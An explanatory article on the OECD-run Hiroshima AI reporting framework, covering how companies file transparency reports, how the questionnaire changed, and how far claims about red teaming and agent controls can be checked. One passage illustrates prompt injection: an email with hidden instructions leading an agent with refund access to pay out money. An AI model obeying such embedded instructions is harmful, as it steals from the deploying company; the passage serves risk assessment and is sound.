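# Voluntary AI transparency reporting as audit evidence: how it works, when it can be believed, and what it is worth

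## What is voluntary AI transparency reporting, and where does it fit in AI governance?

Voluntary AI transparency reporting means publishing information about AI systems, or about how an organisation manages their risks, without a legal duty to do so. Most of the organisations that do it are companies that build AI models or applications (developers) or use them in their own work (deployers). Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer a common international questionnaire, the HAIP Reporting Framework, which is named after the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and called "the Hiroshima framework" here. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs it for the G7 and publishes the answers on its website.

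The second International AI Safety Report, a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, found that most AI risk management initiatives remain voluntary and that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Much of what outsiders know about a developer's precautions therefore comes from the developer. Auditors, regulators and corporate buyers who want to rely on that account need to know what kind of document it is and what evidence supports it.

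### The governance stack

Researchers often describe AI governance as a series of layers, from broad aims to enforceable rules. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) places the Hiroshima framework in the middle, linking high-level principles to day-to-day practice.

Principles are at the top. They are short statements of aims, loose enough for governments with very different legal systems to sign. The G7 leaders agreed on eleven of them in October 2023 (*G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct*, National Law Review, 2023). Principles provide little beyond a shared vocabulary and a direction.

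Codes of conduct turn the aims into actions. The Hiroshima Code, which the G7 announced together with its principles, lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. They include testing before release, public reporting, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and marking AI-generated content.

The next layer is public reports, in which a named company describes what it does about such actions. Principles and codes apply to everyone, so a report is the first place in the stack where a reader learns about a specific firm and can later hold it to what it reported.

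Technical standards describe a process in enough detail for an outsider to check whether a company follows it. For instance, ISO 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Microsoft says that products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot are certified against this standard. Auditors check a company's account of itself, using access that the public lacks.

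Some laws make transparency mandatory. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to say how such laws will affect actual risk.

The layers of the stack overlap. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, but its purpose is to help them comply with the AI Act. A company that follows the code is therefore also preparing to show a regulator that it complies with the law.

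### What companies publish

Voluntary disclosures come in several forms. Some are company-wide reports. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), for example, covers topics ranging from a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities to training for older people affected by AI-enabled fraud. Most Hiroshima filings are also company-wide, but the OECD sets the questions. A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards.

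A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level, and before development continues for one that reaches "Critical". A risk report is the developer's argument, with supporting evidence, about how large the risk from its models is. It is closely related to the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given setting.

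Companies also answer questions from outside bodies that grade them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sends companies a survey. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated nine companies on 37 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+. The survey replies can lack detail. In the institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's entry on its whistleblowing policy only refers to the company's own transparency pages and adds that Anthropic expects to "share more publicly in the near future".

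Some of these documents describe an institution and others a single model, and readers can go wrong by confusing the two. A system card may show how often one model failed a test but omit who in the company had the power to stop the release. Institutional reports cover who makes such decisions, how staff rank risks, and which outsiders they consult. Bogen and colleagues point out that these reports connect individual technical products to the organisation that shaped them. However, they are vaguer about which product a statement covers. Of the first 24 Hiroshima filings, 13 described company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with material on specific models, and one concentrated on models. In a company-wide report, "We test our models" might refer to every model the firm has released or only the flagship.

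Internal documentation is the set of records a company keeps for its own staff, such as test logs, lists of known risks with a person responsible for each, and minutes of the meeting that approved a launch. Engineers and managers use it to find problems and deal with them. A public disclosure is for outsiders and typically has less detail. Some of the omissions are legitimate, since a full log of successful attacks on a model would also help attackers, and the OECD tells Hiroshima filers to leave out confidential, proprietary and personal information. A gap between the internal records and the public report is therefore not in itself a sign of concealment. But readers cannot tell from the report alone whether the company's practices are thorough, and Bogen and colleagues say public reporting is unlikely to be enough for that.

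### Claims, evidence and audits

Five terms from auditing are useful here. A *claim* is a company's statement about its systems or practices that could be true or false. *Evidence* is any record, test result or observation that makes a claim more or less likely to be true. *Criteria* are the stated requirements an auditor uses to judge a claim or practice. An *audit* is an independent examination of claims or practices against criteria, with access to information that is not public. *Assurance* is the confidence an audit gives readers, and it comes in levels.

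A company might claim, "We test models with adversarial experts before release." Adversarial experts attack a model on purpose, for instance by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it, a practice usually called red teaming. Dated logs of the attacks and contracts with the testers would be evidence for the claim. But an auditor could not yet reach a finding, because "test", "experts" and "before release" are all vague. One afternoon with two consultants would satisfy the claim as written. The auditor also needs specific criteria, such as two weeks of testing by outside specialists for every major model and a named executive who reads the results before launch.

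The word "audit" has a broad meaning in this field. Bengio and colleagues count a company's reviews of itself as audits. Such reviews can be useful to the company's managers but give outside readers much less evidence.

### One claim, followed down the stack

The red-teaming claim exists at every layer in some form, and its content changes on the way down.

The OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence addresses how systems behave "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". This passage appears in a note to the first question of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. It implies that someone should find out what happens when people misuse a system, but governments and companies can endorse that principle without running any tests.

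Action 1 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* recommends that developers combine internal testing with independent external testing, using methods such as red teaming. Developers should test at several points, particularly before deployment, and document the testing. The action lists risks to attend to, including offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Action 3 adds that developers should publish the results of red teaming.

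The Code turns the vague aim into a specific practice, with a stated time for doing it and a written record. It also narrows the aim, because it addresses only organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers still have plenty of room for judgement. They are to act "in line with a risk-based approach", and the Code doesn't set a number of testers, a minimum duration or a result that would bar a release.

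The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had an open question on how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fairly full answer. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same day, answers with one sentence directing the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. Both companies filed again in 2026.

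OpenAI's answer turns the general practice into a dated statement by a named firm, specific enough for someone to contradict. But it omits the outcome, including how many weaknesses the testers found and how many remained at launch, and does not mention what finding would have delayed the launch. For detail, the reader has to go to the system card. Anthropic's reply may lead to just as much information, but the reader has to leave the filing to get it, and a company can revise a web page later.

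In June, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the form, which covers red teaming with two tick-boxes, one for internal red teams and one for independent third parties. Ticks are easy to count across companies, but they don't show whether a firm hired two testers or a hundred. Companies also answer a separate written question about who decides to deploy and what evidence they need, which recovers some of the lost detail.

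Bengio and colleagues explain that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model all influence what the team finds. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little access or money. A company can therefore honestly report that its red team found nothing even if the testing was poor, and only the internal test record would reveal this. OpenAI's filing states that staff document test results, and that model developers, product teams and risk reviewers are among those who review them. An auditor who reads this knows which record to request, but the public does not get to see it.

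An independent auditor who has read the file can publish a finding on whether the testing took place and met the criteria, without disclosing the attacks. This gives readers a second opinion, but they must rely on the auditor's competence and independence, which they often cannot judge. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model.

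There may be no such finding for many companies. Frontier safety frameworks have no standardised external audits, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of the twelve companies it assessed a zero even for involving internal audit.

Government testing fills part of the gap. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let American and British government institutes test their models before deployment. This third-party evaluation is narrower than an audit because the institutes can learn how a model behaves under attack without learning whether the company's own red team did what the company reported.

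A legal duty is the only layer of AI governance that reaches companies that would never volunteer a report. But lawmakers write for many firms at once, so the detail tends to end up in less binding documents. In the EU, for example, the Code of Practice contains the guidance on evaluations, risk assessment and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Requiring companies to disclose their testing is also weaker than requiring them to test well.

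### Evidence, or self-description?

Some supporters of the Hiroshima framework regard the reports as an evidence layer, a body of material on which others can build. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* compares them to the standard risk disclosures made by banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. It argues that AI companies answering the same questions every year would likewise produce "comparable, repeatable disclosures", which governments could aggregate and compare. The first 20 filings give this argument some support. From them, OECD analysts could report that many organisations use adversarial testing such as red teaming, which no single company's report could have shown. Even a thin description gives a regulator with little other information about testing practice a starting point.

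The opposing view is that the filings are unverified self-description. Companies attest to their own accuracy. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that every question has an answer and that the links work, but not whether the content is true. Bogen and colleagues found most responses in the first cycle high-level and hard to verify. Few included figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what a company already does from what it plans to do. On this view, the filings together show what companies are willing to write about themselves, and they were not really "comparable" because some firms wrote about a model and others about their whole organisation.

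A company's claim is evidence only if the company would have been less likely to make it had it been false. If a company that does no serious red teaming would write the same sentence as one that does, the sentence is no evidence of red teaming, however many companies write it. OpenAI's general statement that its red-teaming processes are "rigorous" is close to that case. Its statement about more than 100 outside testers is better evidence, because those testers are in a position to know whether it is true. The two statements appear a few lines apart in the same answer, and the form has no way to show that they deserve different weight. Bogen and colleagues want filers to mark which parts of a submission have been independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings.

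## How does the Hiroshima reporting framework work, and who files reports?

The Hiroshima framework took 21 months to go from a summit to a working questionnaire. The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit, when generative AI models were spreading quickly. That October, the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed the Code and promised to review it as the technology changed, but had no system yet for checking whether companies followed it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7's digital ministers committed to monitoring how organisations applied the Code, and they turned to the OECD for a method.

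The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from companies, academics and civil society groups, then piloted it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI auditing, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), covered the Code's 11 actions one at a time with a mix of yes/no questions, tick-boxes and open text. One of its more pointed questions asked filers to describe the limitations of their quantitative tests, which an auditor would want to know early. The final version reduced this question to the words "with what caveats" inside a longer one.

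The OECD opened the framework for actual filings on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025), thirteen companies had already pledged to file, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first deadline was 15 April.

### Filing a report

Under the OECD's rules, an organisation can file if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative that has since joined forces with the OECD's own AI work), or that has signed the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Almost any type of organisation can file, although the G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced systems. The filers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a Korean preparatory school.

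The filer answers the questions in an online form. Staff can circulate a Word copy within the company first, since several departments usually hold the answers. In its instructions for the 2026 pilot, the OECD estimated that the whole process takes three to four hours, depending on how easily filers can get the information. That is too short to investigate a large company's testing practice, so the estimate only makes sense if filers are summarising records and policies they already have.

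The organisation then attests to its own answers. In version 1, filers ticked a box to confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, the information was "accurate and truthful at the time of submission". The attestation therefore remains true even if the company drops a reported practice a week later, or if the report contains an error that the staff who filled in the form had no reason to suspect. The published questionnaire has no line for a named executive to sign.

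OECD staff then check for missing answers and broken links, and confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country. These checks do not cover the substance of the answers. According to the disclaimer on its public list of reports, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before it publishes them.

The completeness check is easy to pass because "not applicable" counts as an answer. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, gave that answer for several sections of its 2025 filing, saying it did not deploy advanced AI systems. The link check confirms only that a page exists, so readers still have to check whether the page supports the answer.

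The OECD can request supporting information that stays out of the public record and ask for an extra submission between annual reports. If its staff regularly asked for test logs, the framework would begin to resemble an audit. But the rules do not require them to ask for anything or to tell the public what they received.

The OECD then publishes each report in full on its website, under the organisation's name. It received 31 reports between June and September 2026 and published all of them on 2 October, so the facts a company attested to in June were three or four months old when the public first read them.

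Finally, the organisation has to complete the form again at least every 12 months.

### Version 1: mostly open questions

The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes:

1. how the organisation finds and evaluates risks
2. how it reduces them and keeps its systems secure
3. what it publishes about its AI systems
4. who is responsible for AI inside the organisation, and how staff handle incidents
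5. ways to show that AI made a piece of content
6. spending and research on AI safety
7. benefits to society, such as teaching people about AI

Nearly all the questions called for free text, with no length limit, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. A typical question was "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" The OECD would accept an answer that described a test a model failed, the fix, and the result of the second test, but it would also accept a statement that test results feed into the company's mitigation process.

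Several questions combined separate topics. One covered the metrics a company uses to evaluate risk, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards people who do. A filer could address only the first part and still pass the completeness check. Other questions overlapped. Two neighbouring ones both concerned how the organisation shares information about incidents. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of filers answered some questions by referring to their earlier answers.

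The form also lacked guidance on which role filers should write from. Many companies build AI products on another firm's model, so they can count as both developers and deployers. Of the first 24 filers, Bogen and colleagues counted eight that wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. The other ten mixed the two roles or did something else.

### Version 2.0: tick-boxes, roles and agents

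After a second pilot, with organisations from seven countries, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers in Paris. The G7 (2026) ministers commended the new version in their declaration the next day.

The revised form keeps the seven themes and cuts the numbered questions from 39 to 31. That overstates how much shorter the form became, since most questions now have lettered follow-ups. The cybersecurity question alone has four lists with about 30 checkboxes in total, followed by a request for a written description. But ticking boxes is quick, and the OECD wanted to make filing easier for small and medium-sized firms.

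Filers first identify themselves as model developers, application developers, deployers or some combination. Symbols beside each question show which roles it is meant for. For example, the OECD recommends the question on training data sources only to model developers, and the question on board and executive oversight to all filers.

In the cybersecurity lists, a company can also tick a box stating that it has delegated these responsibilities by contract to its model or infrastructure provider. An auditor who sees this box ticked knows that the evidence for that control is probably in the provider's files.

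Most of the tick-box lists have space for free text. The list of ways to find and evaluate risks has 17 named practices, from internal red teaming to tests in under-represented languages. Filers who use outside red teams also state whether any national AI safety institutes took part. That answer is easier to check than most because there are few such institutes and each knows which companies it has worked with.

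Version 1 did not cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy. Version 2.0 has a question about them that begins "Do you develop or deploy agentic AI systems". Companies that answer yes then tick the controls they use, such as limits on an agent's actions, human approval for sensitive steps, monitoring, and logs. They can also tick "Not currently implemented". Many of the yes/no questions also let a company report that something is missing, but the other lists of controls generally have no such box, so a reader can't tell whether the company lacks an unticked control or has it and left the box blank.

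These boxes already provide figures that the 2025 form could not. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that filed between June and September build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks.

Version 2.0 also changed the treatment of severe risks. Version 1 mentioned "unreasonable risks" only as an example, in a question about how companies classify risk. Filers now have to explain how they define "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered" unreasonable. A threshold might be a dangerous capability, such as real help with building a biological weapon, or a level of harm. A developer with a frontier safety framework should be able to answer precisely. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead, so no company has to set a threshold in order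 to answer.

The question on systemic risks is weaker because filers don't have to name a systemic risk that their own products might cause, or estimate its size. It covers risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts". Filers tick the groups they work with to reduce these risks, from public authorities to the media, and give examples.

Two further items come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of voluntary promises. They are the box on under-represented languages and a question about whether the company publishes statistics on how people use its AI. A company can therefore report on more than one set of commitments in a single filing.

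Much of this resembles the recommendations Bogen and colleagues made in January 2026, which called for questions matched to roles and a mix of structured and open answers. The OECD did not adopt their proposal on audits, and version 2.0 has no field for showing which answers an outside auditor has reviewed. Bogen and colleagues also wanted companies to separate current practices from plans, but the form invites this in only a few places.

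The new format makes reports from the same year easier to compare with each other, but harder to compare with reports filed in the old format. If a company ticks "audit logging" in 2026 after writing nothing about logs in 2025, it may have introduced logging in between, or it may have had logs for years without mentioning them. Comparisons over time will be clearer once companies have filed on version 2.0 twice.

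### The HAIP Brand and delisting

Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire qualify for the "HAIP Brand". The OECD displays their names, logos and reports on its website.

According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the brand represents "a global commitment to transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". Under the rules, however, a listing is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or AI systems, or a certification that it complies with the Code. The OECD adds that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A buyer who sees the emblem can infer only that the company has publicly committed to the Code and filled in a form, and has to read the report to learn more.

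The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page on any of four grounds:

- The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country.
- It has not completed the questionnaire in over a year.
- It does not respond in time to a request for an extra submission.
- It acted in a way that is out of line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

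Only the last ground concerns whether a report is true. It could make delisting a serious sanction, because it covers a company's conduct as well as its words. But the OECD doesn't verify reports, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a whistleblower, a journalist or a court case. The published rules don't explain how an outsider could submit such evidence or who would decide. An organisation also only "may" lose its listing, so the OECD is free to do nothing.

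No delisting is publicly known. The 12-month rule would have been the easiest to apply, but the dates on the public list suggest that the OECD has not enforced it strictly. On 30 November 2026, nine organisations had gone more than a year without a new report (ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake), and their old reports were all still online. They may still have lost the brand, because the OECD could remove a company from the brand page and leave its old report in the archive.

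Most of the companies that did renew were late too. Fourteen of them had published their first reports by the end of April 2025 and did not file again until June 2026 or later. Only Hitachi and Infosys, which first reported in November and December 2025, renewed within a year. The OECD is partly responsible, because it announced in March 2026 that a streamlined version of the framework would be available shortly (*Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026), which gave companies a good reason to wait.

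### Who files

On 30 November 2026, the public list held 60 reports from 44 organisations. The OECD published 25 of them in 2025, including 19 by the end of April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations that filed those 19, which range from Google and Microsoft to very small consultancies. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 more reports from June to September 2026. Another four appeared in November, from By My Side Labs in Korea, Cognisant in Japan, Odysai in France and SUHUL in the United States.

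The filers come from 11 countries, although 57 had joined the Friends Group, the governments that support the Hiroshima process, by January 2026. In 2025, Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 reports, American ones filed seven and French ones filed none. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, ten French organisations filed, which made France the largest source of reports. Japan had launched the process during its own presidency. Recruitment by the host government seems to matter a good deal, and if so, the French numbers may fall after France's presidency ends.

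Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have filed in both years. Neither Meta nor xAI has filed or appears on the OECD's list of pledges, and there are no reports from China. Seventeen organisations helped to design the framework as members of the task force that advised the OECD, but fewer than half of them had filed when Bogen and colleagues looked.

### Renewals and pledges

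Comparing the OECD's own lists as of 30 November 2026 yields two counts that give a rough idea of how committed the participants are.

First, 16 of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 (64%) had filed again. That rate is fairly high for a voluntary exercise that had changed its form in the meantime. Amazon and SoftBank are the largest of the nine that had not renewed, so cost is very unlikely to have stopped them. TELUS Digital is also among the nine, but its parent company, TELUS, did file again.

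When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named 56 organisations, including Google, that had pledged to complete a report on the new form. Six months later, 21 of them had done so. By contrast, all 13 companies that pledged at the 2025 launch published reports, 12 of them within three months and Amazon in October.

The weaker result in 2026 comes mainly from newcomers. Sixteen of the 56 had filed a report in 2025, and 11 of them filed again. Of the 40 that had never filed, only ten filed in 2026. The newcomers include many small French AI firms, which may have signed up at the launch without anyone on staff to prepare a report. That explanation does not fit all of them, since Capgemini, Mistral AI and Zalando also did not file.

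Fourteen organisations, including Anthropic and NTT, filed in 2026 without appearing on the list of pledges, so the lack of a pledge was also a poor guide to whether an organisation would file.

None of the organisations that have yet to file has broken its pledge so far, because the pledge had no binding deadline. The OECD had encouraged organisations to file by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis, and has since moved that cut-off to 15 January 2027.

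## What do the Hiroshima reports say, and how much of it can be checked?

The fullest outside study of the Hiroshima reports came out in January 2026. Bogen and colleagues wrote it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and collected 110 survey responses. They also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, practitioners at large developers and deployers, and civil society representatives.

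The reports are the strongest part of this evidence because anyone can reread them and disagree. The survey is weaker because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample probably leans towards people who already follow AI governance. Even so, about half the respondents knew of the framework without knowing it in detail. Bogen and colleagues also asked filers in the questionnaire whether completing the report had encouraged changes to their internal policies, but they don't give the tally. They base their findings about the framework's benefits on written comments and interviews.

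The Brookings study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are general donors to Brookings, and that one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. These ties are a reason for some caution about the study's praise for the framework, but less so about its criticisms of large developers.

### Long reports, short answers

Microsoft filed the longest of the 24 reports, at 60 pages. The shortest, at nine pages, came from Data Privacy and AI, a German consulting firm with fewer than ten employees. Half of the reports were 17 pages or shorter. All nine Japanese reports were 18 pages or shorter, while the median American report was 28 pages.

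A report's length is a poor guide to its content. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable and still produced the second-longest report, at 43 pages. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages. Anthropic's report is ten pages long and consists mostly of one-line answers, so the printed questions must take up much of the space.

Much of the difference comes from links to pages outside the report, which about a third of the filers relied on heavily. Some used links to add detail to a written answer, and others gave a link instead of an answer. Anthropic is an extreme case. In 2025, 36 of its 39 answers linked to the company's own web pages, and most of those answers added nothing else. Once a linked page changes, nobody can tell what the company was reporting when it filed.

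Large firms with plenty of existing documentation linked to it the most, while smaller firms tended to write their answers out. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the companies under the closest public scrutiny, which also have the most staff to spare, may give less detail in their filings than lesser-known companies.

The content also varied by type of business. Telecoms operators and IT services firms described ethics committees, legal reviews and security procedures that they had extended to AI, but wrote little about the risks of the most advanced models. Small developers often described their testing in detail and said little about who is in charge. Some small firms wrote their reports like audits, citing many standards, apparently to look more mature than their size would suggest.

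Numbers were scarce across all these groups, and OpenAI's answer on metrics is typical. It lists types of measurement the company makes, such as how often its systems flag outputs and how performance differs between demographic groups, and includes sensible caveats about risks that are hard to measure. It contains no measured values, and the company refers readers to its system cards and research for those.

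Most filers also made it hard to tell current practices from plans, often through their choice of verb. For example, OpenAI writes that "material findings can be fed back into model update cycles", which would be true of a company that does this after every test or one that could but never has.

The answers lack detail partly because of how the questions were worded. Many amounted to "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully in one word. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks, and the form required nothing more. Companies also tended to report that they had privacy policies without saying what the policies require, such as how to keep personal details out of training data.

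### From "many" to 26 of 31

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its analysis of the first 20 reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the analysis in ten findings, some of which are useful to anyone looking for evidence. For instance, companies that sell to consumers publish system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, so a corporate customer may already have better material than the public filing. Most filers tell users when they are dealing with AI, but technical marks such as watermarks were still at the pilot stage, mostly at larger firms.

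The summary gives these findings in words such as "most", "many" and "a small number". Free text is hard to count, and a reader who learns that "many organisations" use red teaming can't tell whether that means 8 or 18 of the 20.

The tick-boxes in version 2.0 made answers easier to count. In November and December 2026 the OECD's analysts published their first results from the 31 reports filed between June and September.

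Their figures on AI agents are the most detailed so far. Of the 26 organisations with agents, the OECD counts 20 (77%) that report specific practices for identifying the risks and 16 that describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight (31%) describe assessing the whole system rather than the model alone. A whole-system assessment covers the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other software it connects to, and the work it is part of.

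The last figure matters because much of the danger from an agent comes from the systems it is connected to. Suppose a company gives a model access to its customer service inbox and its refund system. A stranger can then send it an email with hidden instructions to pay out a refund. The company would not find this risk by testing the model alone in a chat window, where it may behave well.

### What a ticked box can show

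The share of filers that tick a box shows how many were willing to say they follow a practice. If nearly all of them report a control, a regulator can reasonably ask a company without it to explain why. A low share shows where practice may be weak. Twenty organisations report some agent-specific practice but only eight describe assessing the whole system, so whole-system assessment is an obvious place for an auditor to start.

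The drop from 20 to eight is only a rough measure. The description behind the figure of 20 closely matches the wording of a tick-box on the form. The eight are organisations that described such an assessment in their reports. That count leaves out any company that assesses its whole system but wrote only about its model, so eight is closer to a minimum. The two numbers differ partly because companies do different things and partly because writing a description takes more effort than ticking a box.

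The percentages also cover only organisations that chose to report. Meta and xAI, for example, are not among the 31, so the figures don't cover their practices. The 77% is based on only 26 organisations, so one company changing its answer would move it by almost four percentage points. New filers can move it further. If ten more organisations with agents filed next year and five of them reported agent-specific practices, the share would fall to 69% (25 of 36), even though no company had dropped a practice. To see whether practice is improving, an analyst has to follow the same companies from one year to the next.

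Each organisation that files a report counts once, whatever its size. Those with agents range from one with a handful of internal research agents to one with agent features in thousands of product releases. A tick from the larger user of agents could mean that its staff check every release or that they checked only one.

Two companies can also tick the same box for different activities. The OECD's form has a box for "internal red teaming", and its footnote defines the term as imitating an attack on "an enterprise's security posture". This is the older cybersecurity meaning, in which testers try to break into a company's network rather than provoke harmful output from a model. OpenAI's 2025 filing includes both kinds. The company hired outsiders to try to provoke harmful output from GPT-4o and worked with a security firm, SpecterOps, on simulated attacks against its corporate and cloud systems.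 A firm that does only one of these can tick the box in good faith, so a count of ticked boxes will combine the two activities.

Some ticked boxes provide almost no information because any company would tick them. One of the copyright options is to "refrain from the unlawful circumvention of technological protection measures", and a company that left it unticked would seem to be admitting that it broke the law. Another option describes AI training as "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". That is closer to a legal argument about copyright than to a practice, and no test log could confirm it.

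Tick-boxes work best when the form also requires something readers can look up. For example, a company that ticks "paid rewards" for people who report flaws must also give a web address or details of the programme. Anyone can then visit the page, read the terms and, in principle, report a flaw to see what happens.

### One answer, sentence by sentence

Readers should learn more from written answers than from ticked boxes, though how much more depends on what the company writes. In April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question about how they test whether a model is fit to leave development. The table below sorts the 15 sentences of OpenAI's answer by who can check them: any reader using public sources, only someone with inside access, or nobody. If a sentence makes several claims, the table classifies it by the main one.

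| What OpenAI's sentence states | Who can check it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Its red teaming before deployment is "rigorous" | Nobody | There is no stated standard of rigour |
| It uses both people and automated tools | Insiders | Test logs of both kinds |
| Adversarial testing means experts trying to make a model misbehave | Nobody | This is a definition, with no claim about conduct |
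| Outside organisations, such as cybersecurity firms, add their perspectives | Insiders | Contracts, since the sentence names no firm |
| An external Red Teaming Network helps inform its risk assessments | Insiders | Risk assessments that use members' findings |
| The network's members come from many fields and backgrounds | Insiders | The membership list |
| A web page describes the network | Anyone | Opening the page |
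| More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o before launch | Insiders | Names, contracts and dates |
| They had access to successive versions for several months | Insiders | Access logs |
| The GPT-4o system card gives a detailed description | Anyone | Reading the system card |
| Third-party test results inform its model reviews | Insiders | Minutes of the reviews |
| It has worked with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR and Apollo | Anyone | Statements from those bodies |
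| It reports such findings "where possible and relevant", as with its o1 model | Anyone, for o1 | The o1 system card |
| Red teaming "may" also happen periodically or after changes | Nobody | "May" is compatible with never |
| Its bug bounty programme allows good-faith red teaming | Anyone | The programme's terms |

Anyone can check five of the sentences, insiders can check seven, and nobody can check the other three. A few could arguably be grouped differently. For example, the web page about the Red Teaming Network shows that the network exists, so a generous reader might count the sentence about it as publicly checkable. But that sentence is mainly about what the network does for OpenAI's risk assessments, which can't be verified from the page.

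Two of the five public sentences only refer the reader to another document. The other three are easier to check, mostly because they involve somebody outside the company. METR and Apollo are independent organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They can confirm or deny that they worked with OpenAI, so a false statement about them would be risky. But a reader can confirm only that the collaboration took place. The phrase "where possible and relevant" allows OpenAI to omit some of their findings, and only OpenAI and the testers know what, if anything, it left out.

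The figure of more than 100 testers belongs in the inside group, although it looks like the most solid fact in the answer. A system card that repeats the number adds no independent support, because it comes from the same company. Any one of the testers could confirm having taken part, but confirming the total would require the full list.

Companies could easily move some of the inside claims into the public group. In its answer on testing, OpenAI mentions unnamed "cybersecurity firms", but later in the same filing it names SpecterOps. The name reveals nothing useful to an attacker, and it gives a journalist or customer someone to contact.

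Anthropic answered the same question with one sentence pointing to its Transparency Hub. That answer scores 100% by this method because anyone could check whether the cited section existed, but it makes no claim about testing. A company could therefore get a high share of checkable sentences without writing anything of substance. The measure should instead be the number of facts about the company's conduct that a reader can check.

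When Anthropic answered directly, its answers were sometimes easier to check than OpenAI's. It said it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release. A reader can list the releases and look for the cards, and one missing card would prove the statement false. Anthropic also said its public documentation includes every type of information listed in the question, from red-teaming results to the risks a model poses to society. That claim is broad, but anyone can check it against the documents in an afternoon. Its statement that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after that is just as precise, but only someone with the training records can check it.

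Small firms can be equally precise. The OECD quotes a 2026 report in which a business with fewer than ten employees says it assesses each AI tool for "which connectors and tools it can reach" and what it could do without a person acting. This claim concerns agents rather than red teaming, and checking it requires inside access, but it is easy to test because it covers every tool. A customer could ask for the list of tools and the assessment of each. A firm that small may have only a few tools, and one without an assessment would disprove the claim, while few sentences in OpenAI's longer answer could be disproved so clearly.

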